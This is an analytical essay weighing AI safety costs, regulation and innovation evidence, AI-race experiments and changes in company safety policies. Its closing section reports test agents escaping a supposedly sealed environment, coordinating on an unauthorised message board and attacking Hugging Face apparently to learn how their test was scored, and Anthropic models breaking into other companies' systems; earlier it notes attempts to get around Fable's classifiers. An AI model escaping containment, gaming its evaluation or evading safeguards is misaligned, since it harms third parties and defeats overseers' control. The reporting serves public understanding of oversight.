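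Biology questions are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating poisons from snake venom. The company therefore launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. It said waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the whole model by "weeks or months". In August, it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules and cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. People could then ask about their blood results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

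This was probably better for customers than holding Fable back. The biologists would have had to wait either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. The argument depends on the safeguards working, because a delay would also have kept the model from people trying to get around them.

Fable's safeguards could interrupt routine programming work. it-daily's *False Positives* reports that Fable switched to the older model when developers asked it to find unused lines of code, and that words such as "hook" or "unsafe" could set off the safeguards. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust.

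One attempt to avoid false alarms drew complaints. Anthropic had also limited Fable's help with building frontier language models, but at first it didn't tell users when the limit applied. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower and rarely catches innocent requests. In response to the complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, apologised, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as a result.

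Being open with customers therefore had a drawback. It was still clearly the right decision, because a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may blame the idea being tested and waste weeks.

False alarms increased again that summer. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. But the company also says several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, programmers put up with more interruptions for very little extra protection, although the change helped bring Fable back.

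### Staff, computing power and sales

In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Those people could have been improving the model or building something else. An outside programme that paid people to find weaknesses added more than 1,000 hours of testing.

Some costs continue after release. According to Anthropic's support pages, the classifiers check every request to Fable, including Fable 5.2, so even harmless questions use a little extra computing power. The company also keeps business customers' Fable traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its official evaluation under those terms because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Businesses with confidential data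 may also have declined to use Fable under those terms.

The resources needed for safety training vary widely. Tice and colleagues' extra documents lengthened the training text by only about 1%, but this required generating about 7.5 million of them. Sun, Liu and colleagues used 1,024 specialised chips to train the 671-billion-parameter model. Most university departments could not obtain that many chips, though a leading company easily could.

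Anthropic's sales kept growing. Its annualised revenue, the current rate of sales extended over a year, was $47 billion in May according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and a valuation in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* implies about $65 billion for July. Customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers, which fits the claim that alignment helps sales, but sales might have grown faster without the restrictions.

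In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic was short of computing power and had a strong new competitor in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the safeguards may not explain the slowdown. Willison (2026) notes that the shortage prompted the company's plan to remove Fable from its subscriptions, and thinks competition forced it to drop the plan.

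The largest known drawback of Fable's safeguards was therefore lost access for certain customers, especially biologists and security researchers, while most people lost little. The cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. In its posts about launching, restoring and adjusting Fable, Anthropic doesn't disclose how many people work on the safeguards, how much computing power the classifiers use, or how many sales the restrictions lost. The company could estimate the lost sales by checking whether biology customers increased their spending more than others did after the August update.

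## Whether regulation has slowed or helped innovation

Anthropic chose Fable's safeguards itself and could loosen them when they blocked too many biologists, but a developer can't loosen a law. AI laws are new, but governments have regulated drugs, medical devices and aircraft for decades, and economists have tried to measure how this has affected the flow of new products.

### How an approval test can open a market or close it

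Suppose several companies sell software that reads X-rays. A good program is worth $100,000 to a hospital and costs its maker $60,000 per hospital to install and support. A bad one is worth nothing. Half the programs are bad, and hospitals can't tell which.

If hospitals can't tell good programs from bad ones, they will pay at most $50,000, the average value. Makers of good programs lose money at that price and leave, so only bad programs remain and hospitals stop buying. Economists call this a market for "lemons", American slang for faulty used cars. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argues that drug approval prevents this kind of collapse by certifying quality, which private companies may find hard. Certification makes approved drugs worth more, so it may encourage companies to invent them.

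Now suppose a regulator tests each program, and approval costs the maker $500,000. Hospitals will pay up to $100,000 for an approved program, which leaves $40,000 per sale to cover the approval. The market exists again, but only for companies with at least 13 customers. A company with fewer can't afford to take part, however good its program is. A long review adds to the cost, because the company has to pay its staff while it has nothing to sell.

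### American drugs after 1962

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. Congress then required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the agency control over trials on people. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, helped push the law through. The FDA had kept it off the market under the old rules, but those rules allowed companies to let doctors try unapproved drugs on patients. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

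Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs companies introduced with chemical formulas new to the market. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951 to 1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963 to 1970.

Drug companies might have introduced fewer drugs after 1962 because they were running out of ideas or customers, so Peltzman estimated how many they would have introduced without the law passed that year. His formula predicts more new drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors were high about two years earlier, and fewer when many drugs already exist. It accounts for nearly all of the fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. For the years after 1962, it predicts about 41 a year, 25 more than companies introduced.

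The formula is based on only 15 years of data, so it could fit those years well and still forecast badly. Comparing the United States with Britain is a better check, because a worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would buy less of a useless drug once they had some experience of it. He found that demand for new drugs had changed little after four years, even before the law, and concluded that patients had not been wasting much money. As Seidman reports them, his estimates of the law's yearly effects were roughly:

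| Effect of the 1962 law | Gain or loss to consumers per year |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs, and less information about them | −$300 million to −$400 million |
| Less competition, so higher prices | −$50 million |

The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. These figures leave out safety, which Peltzman examined separately. He thought the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor blocked any extraordinary treatment.

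The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's formula already allowed for that. The agency also said that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that the agency's list of important drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant change.

The senators' better objection was that Peltzman used doctors' choices to measure what drugs were worth, although doctors neither took the drugs nor paid for them, and got much of their information from the manufacturers. A drug can sell well for years without helping patients much, just as an app can keep people clicking without helping them much.

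William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared individual drugs in Britain and the United States. British doctors could prescribe oxprenolol, for example, to some asthma patients who couldn't tolerate the equivalent heart drug sold in America. He concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. The FDA had told the Senate that Americans weren't missing any safe and effective drugs, but the head of its drugs bureau later retracted such statements.

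Some of the delay came from how the agency worked. According to FDA staff, one official who distrusted drug companies had the power to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. After managers removed such bottlenecks, Wardell said the FDA had improved markedly while still enforcing the same basic law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports a larger improvement since Congress began to reform the process in 1992. The median review time has fallen from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while approvals have risen. These review times don't include the years of trials before a company applies.

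The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs, but weaker that it left patients worse off, because the second claim depends on how well doctors could judge drugs without the law.

### Stents, and devices that doctors already know

A stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open. The United States requires proof that a stent is safe and effective, while the European Union long asked only whether it was safe. Penn LDI's *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* reports that about 85% of the stents that reached the American market had been tested in a published clinical trial.

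In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used this difference to estimate how much testing is worthwhile. In their model, doctors learn more about which stents work from a longer trial, but it costs more and makes patients wait. They couldn't distinguish the American policy from the best possible one. In an article for LSE, they estimated that the best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules required. An earlier version of the paper estimated that more testing could raise the total benefit in Europe by 20%. It also found that without information from testing, the risk would shut down the market, as it did for the X-ray programs.

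Grennan and Town warn against applying their result too widely. The case for testing is unusually strong for stents, because doctors can't see which one will fail and patients can't easily have it removed.

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data, and Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* summarises the results. A new kind of medical device spends about 34% longer in approval than the first competitor to follow it, which costs the pioneer about 7% of the revenue it can expect over the product's life. Small companies are less likely to go first. A device company can save time by letting a competitor go ahead, unlike companies in models of the AI race, which rush because the first one wins. Stern suggests that regulators could help by publishing guidance earlier.

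A long review provides less new information once doctors know a type of device well. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established devices but not others. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, reports that for devices moved out of the strictest category, patents rose by 15 a year, from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year, from a base of 0.5. About 30% of the additional devices came from companies new to the market.

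Rogers finds that severe injuries and other serious incidents did not increase, and that they fell for mature technologies, perhaps because lawsuits and technical standards partly replaced prior review. Fiedler calls the safety results mixed and somewhat noisy, so they don't rule out a small increase in harm. In slides on the same research, Rogers accepts that there is a compelling case for prior approval of radical, high-risk technologies, which fits the results on stents.

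### The fiftieth employee

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and must appoint a union representative. These rules show what can happen when duties begin abruptly at a certain size, though they don't concern the quality of the company's products.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies producing innovations drops sharply just below 50 employees. A company with 48 employees has less reason to innovate if success means hiring five more. Such companies might differ from others in hidden ways, so the researchers also looked at how companies responded when their export markets grew. Companies normally innovate more when this happens, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. According to ITIF (2021),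 a 2019 version of the study covered more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Because they treat the rules as a tax, they don't count anything workers gained from having a council.

All of the lost patents were for small improvements. A company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to try for something big enough to justify the extra regulation. An AI law that imposed all its duties at one company size, or one level of computing power, could similarly encourage developers to stay just below it. Duties that increased gradually would give them less reason to hold back.

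### The missing apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies anywhere in the world can do with the personal data of people in the EU. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%.

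The loss to users depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose 100 developers each plan an app, and 10 of the apps would be hits. If developers know which ones, a costly new rule will stop only the worst 50, and users lose nothing important. If nobody knows, the 50 apps it stops will include about five hits. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, so success seems hard to predict. They estimate that users will eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

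In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had begun a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, about eight weeks before the law took effect. They also noted that Apple's store had no comparable drop. But Janßen and colleagues had data on Apple too:

| | Google's Play Store | Apple's App Store |
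|---|---|---|
| Apps available | Fell by about a third in 2018 | Continued a slow decline |
| New apps per quarter | Fell by about half | Fell by about half |

The purge is a good explanation for the apps that vanished from Google's store, so the GDPR probably did not drive out a third of all apps. But the purge can't explain why new apps also became rarer on Apple's store. The GDPR could explain that, since developers had known about it since 2016, but so could anything else that made apps less attractive to build. Because the law covered nearly everyone, there was no good comparison group.

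Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. Although the survey missed developers who had given up altogether, it is good evidence that the law stopped some apps, but not that it stopped half of them.

### Cleaner cars and safer aircraft

Rules can also change what companies try to invent. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that recover part of the cost of complying, or even more than all of it. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. A carmaker told to cut emissions will probably put more engineers on the problem, but it is harder to show that their work pays for itself, since they might otherwise have invented something more valuable.

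Abiri says a meta-analysis confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but in his footnote he describes its finding as one about productivity. A second, more cautious review he cites finds that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that rules can lead companies to develop cleaner technologies. Abiri also credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with giving rise to Tesla. The mandate may well have helped, but one company's success can't show what carmakers would have invented without the mandate.

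The research that regulation prompts isn't always what the government wanted. The French labour rules pushed companies towards inventions that replace workers. According to Abiri, American limits on chip exports to China pushed Chinese AI developers to train their models more efficiently. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model after spending only about $6 million on training, though its full development costs were probably much higher.

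Air travel became common as its safety rules became stricter. In 1959, an American or Canadian passenger had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The odds in the United States and Europe are now about 1 in 29 million, which Eguiluz and colleagues attribute to increasingly strict regulation. But engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which frighten customers and destroy expensive aircraft. Safety improvements may also have led to stricter rules, because regulators can demand more as aircraft become safer. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed without a similar airline industry that had no safety rules for comparison. Still, aviation shows that a technology can become part of ordinary life under strict regulation.

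Missing rules have also held back AI in aviation. Will Hunt, then an analyst at Georgetown University, described one case in a Fortune summary of his 2020 report on AI in aviation. Andy Taylor of NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, wanted an AI system to detect when a plane had cleared the runway at Heathrow, so that controllers could attend to other things. His biggest obstacle was the lack of safety rules for such a system. Existing rules for certifying aircraft assume that engineers can check every possible input and output, which is impossible for many AI models. NATS had to build its safety case from scratch, and manufacturers were reluctant to invest in products that future rules might forbid.

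Hunt concludes that businesses should help write good rules instead of worrying about new ones. He is probably right about aviation. But the lack of AI rules was an obstacle only because aviation rules already required proof of safety, so his example doesn't show that regulation would speed up an unregulated industry.

### Whether the choice is a false one

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that "how we regulate matters far more than whether we regulate". The legal scholar Anu Bradford also calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one.

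One of Abiri's main examples is the British financial regulator's sandbox, where companies test new products under supervision. It cut the time companies needed to get authorisation by 40%, and those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Companies that complete testing are probably better than average, so investors might have preferred them anyway. A separate study he cites found a funding increase of only 15%.

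The 40% is also a comparison with the regulator's normal process. Like the FDA's shorter reviews, it shows that a well-run regulator can be much faster than a badly run one, but not that regulation has no drawbacks. Abiri accepts that bad rules can do harm. He says that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

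Bradford, as Abiri summarises her argument, blames Europe's technological lag behind the United States mostly on shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, and much less on digital laws such as the GDPR. This is a good reason not to expect a technology boom if Europe repeals its digital laws. But bankruptcy, immigration and labour rules are regulation too, and the French study found that labour rules reduced innovation. Bradford also accepts that complying with digital laws can be costly, especially for smaller companies.

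The studies of drugs, devices and French companies are therefore consistent with the claim that how much regulation conflicts with innovation depends on what a rule requires and how officials apply it. They don't support the broader claim that the two never conflict.

### What carries over to AI

Abiri has less evidence about AI itself. He cites a survey about digital assets, not AI, in which 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main catalyst for growth. He also reports that IBM cleared data for use about 60% faster after adopting common standards for recording the data's origin. This is IBM's account of its own internal procedures, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a law.

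His most useful case is China, which has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months. Most of the leading models that followed passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. This resembles Stern's finding about medical devices, where the first product waited while officials worked out what to ask for. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while these rules were in force, though they might have done so faster without them.

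The AI Act gives Europe its own sandboxes. Eguiluz and colleagues expect them to give developers early guidance and paperwork that speeds up later approval, and companies that follow the agreed plan will not be fined. This could help most with the pioneer's problem, because a developer can find out what the authority wants before finishing the product.

It is harder to say whether oversight would make people trust or use AI more. "The Market for 'Lemons'" suggests that it should, at least where buyers can't judge quality for themselves. Most Americans in Anthropic's survey wanted the government involved in regulating AI, but that doesn't mean they would use a regulated chatbot more often. A better test would be whether hospitals bought more AI software after a regulator started approving it.

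The clearest reason to be careful with these comparisons is that an AI model can become obsolete during a 16-month trial, while a stent doesn't. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and the better-aligned Opus 4.5 in November. A review as long as the FDA's would have kept both from the public until well into 2026. If every model had to wait that long, people would also spend longer using older, less aligned ones.

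AI also crosses borders more easily than most regulated products. A country that tests stents strictly protects its own patients, whatever its neighbours do. If it tests AI strictly, criminals can still attack it with a model released elsewhere, while its residents wait for the benefits. It can apply its law to every company that serves its residents, as the EU did with the GDPR, but some companies may then stay out of the market rather than comply.

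Finally, a stent does one job, so a trial can measure how well it works. One language model may draft a contract, explain a blood test and look for flaws in a bank's software, and no single trial could cover all of that. The AI Act partly addresses this by setting stricter rules for particular uses, such as recruitment, healthcare and education. A regulator could test an AI system that watches a runway, for example, by checking how often it misses a plane. Regulating by use works less well for Mythos's ability to break into computers, because the model has that ability whatever the customer bought it for.

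## Whether competition has worn down oversight in practice

A law or company policy protects people only while it stays in force. In models of AI races, competitors can push each other into cutting safety work, but this result depends on assumptions about how companies weigh their interests. Two recent experiments tested people, and then language models, in a simple race. Companies' published policies show what has happened to their real promises.

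### A race for a hundred points

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played rival technology companies. Each round, a player chose "safe" development, which moved the company forward one step, or "unsafe" development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points that round. Two players who both chose unsafe got 2 points each, while two who both chose safe got 1 each. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

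Only winners risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The first two columns of figures below are calculated from these rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows what the 338 people in the main analysis did from the second round on.

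| Maximum risk | Average points if both always choose safe | Average points if both always choose unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 10%, players scored slightly higher if both were reckless than if both were cautious, so the 64% isn't surprising. The 56% in the bottom row is surprising, because those players would have done far better if both had stayed safe. But each could gain by taking one shortcut. If a player's rival always chooses safe, the player can win the whole prize by choosing unsafe in one round out of nine, which raises their average from 59 points to about 99.

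Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. The clearest pattern they found when they then looked for others was that people copied their rivals. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, seeing the rival choose unsafe raised the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 70%.

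The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. It also applied only when both players had just chosen the safe option. Because unsafe choices put players ahead, it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

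Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is roughly the best strategy based on the table. A line in the prompt about the executive's appetite for risk could change a model's rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

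A model can make plausible choices without keeping track of the game, though. Pham and colleagues found that a different, small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. So the models' rates are weak evidence of how AI systems would run an AI company.

The human results are more useful, but the game differs from business. Its players don't have to worry about customers, regulators or their reputation, and they can't talk to each other, which probably makes them less careful than a company. But a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas companies bear only part of the harm they cause and so have less reason to be careful. The 56% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI companies cut corners. The finding most likely to apply to them is that people respond to a rival's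 shortcut by taking one themselves, even when they could lose everything.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

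The argument for this clause is sensible, since withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people if criminals can already get it elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the newer tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true. Shorter testing alone doesn't prove that oversight weakened, since a good automated test may find in a day what a person would take weeks to notice.

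Anthropic's promises have changed more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy of September 2023 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, with no mention of rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the promise to delay a dangerous model now lapses if the company loses a significant lead. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

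Only some revisions of safety policies are retreats, and one way to identify them is to ask whether a company with no rivals would have made the same change. Such a company would have no use for OpenAI's clause or for Anthropic's condition about its lead, so competition clearly shaped both. It could still have good reasons to publish more about its risks, which Anthropic also began to do in version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

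Other changes are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerously good at automating AI research or at helping people develop new biological and chemical weapons. Researchers may have learned how to set better thresholds, but a company in a hurry could also move a threshold that its next model was about to cross. To find out which happened, an outsider would have to check whether the newest models would have crossed the old thresholds.

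Outsiders now have more to check. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess in October 2026 was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Inviting the review suggests that Anthropic was open to criticism.

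Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* covers another goal, which was to develop an internal method of finding ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and the company reported success in October 2026. So Anthropic weakened its promise to stop but improved some of its tests and disclosures.

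*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, says it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise it won't keep. The paper welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return, which would be the same copying that the players showed.

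### A pause in releases

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This would be unexpected if competition had simply worn down oversight. Earlier that month, Hong had reported that OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. Unless Anthropic had a much stronger model in private, its written policy might not have required the pause.

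The pause may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because Anthropic was already short of computing power to serve its existing customers. It also covers only releases, so a developer can keep training models and using them for its own research while the public waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As of 2 December, Anthropic hadn't written the pause into its policy and still listed the July version as current, though Amodei says the company hopes to formalise its new steps over time.

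Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but he thinks a race to the top can counteract it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is his own account, and he names no practice that spread this way, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. The approach should work best for practices that appeal to recruits and cost little, and less well for those that mean giving up months of sales.

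### Inside the companies

A published policy doesn't show whether staff have the time or authority to carry it out. The best overview is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people working on qualities of AI products such as fairness, privacy and safety. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, and 106 used interviews.

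Deng and colleagues found that more people in the industry knew about this work, that companies had made it a more regular part of the job, and that staff used more toolkits and guidelines. But those staff often lacked training and support from their organisation, and the tools often didn't fit their products. Some companies had begun to consult users and outside experts, though with considerable friction. Much of this agrees with Kallina and colleagues' findings on participation.

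Competition therefore hasn't simply weakened a strong system of oversight, because there was much less oversight in 2019. But the review is a poor guide to the leading AI developers in 2026. It ends before the events of that year and covers the whole industry, and only two of its 161 studies used controlled experiments. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them inside knowledge of the subject but also an employer with an interest in it.

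In their review, Deng and colleagues also suggest that a law can matter before it takes effect. They advise policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build up their capacity for responsible work. A manager who expects an inspection in two years has a reason to hire people now. Their advice draws on studies of practitioners, and nobody has measured how much a given law increased spending. If they are right, though, repeated delays do further damage because managers learn that they can wait.

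At OpenAI, the problem seems to have been that managers didn't act on staff warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition may explain this, but so may overconfidence, which also affects companies without rivals.

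### Delayed laws and overridden states

The European Union planned to apply the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules by up to 16 months for these uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It argued that the technical standards that companies would need weren't ready. A government with no competitors might have done the same, since companies can't easily follow a standard that doesn't exist. But the Commission also presented the package that included the delay as a way to make European business more competitive.

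In the United States, the argument for loosening regulation has been more openly about winning. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the executive order, he argued that American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win.

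A reasonable argument for replacing state AI laws, unrelated to any race, is that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. Whether replacing them weakens oversight depends on what the national rule requires. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal law with transparency rules similar to those of California and New York, third-party audits, and $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. Anthropic's own draft leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic said the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

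While the White House resisted new laws, it became more involved in individual releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that the government's testing centre, which had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, traces what he calls an ad hoc review framework to the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic agreed to strengthen the model's filters and work with officials on security before the public regained access on 1 July. Officials let only some American organisations use the less restricted Mythos 5.

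This is real oversight, since it kept a commercial product off the market, but it is hard for outsiders to check. The White House later announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but is not releasing it, according to the Center for AI Safety. Developers who haven't seen the framework can't plan for it, and the public can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

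On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outsider should check it again, and a board committee should receive the results and make sure the problems get fixed.

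The design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one below. In the case of OpenAI's ignored warnings, a board committee that could speak directly with the auditors might have learned of the problem even if executives didn't want to hear about it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it, and that the accord's text leaves open whether to turn its steps into law. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". It sets no penalty for a company that ignores its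 auditor and no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. These warnings could be useful even without penalties, because a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped can check its own systems for the same weakness. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

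### Suing after the harm

Many of these promises followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how Anthropic's models also escaped internal tests and got into other companies' systems.

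The damage happened during testing, before any release, so a rule that applies only at public release would have missed it, as would a pause in releases. The accord at least covers training, and it specifically calls for companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

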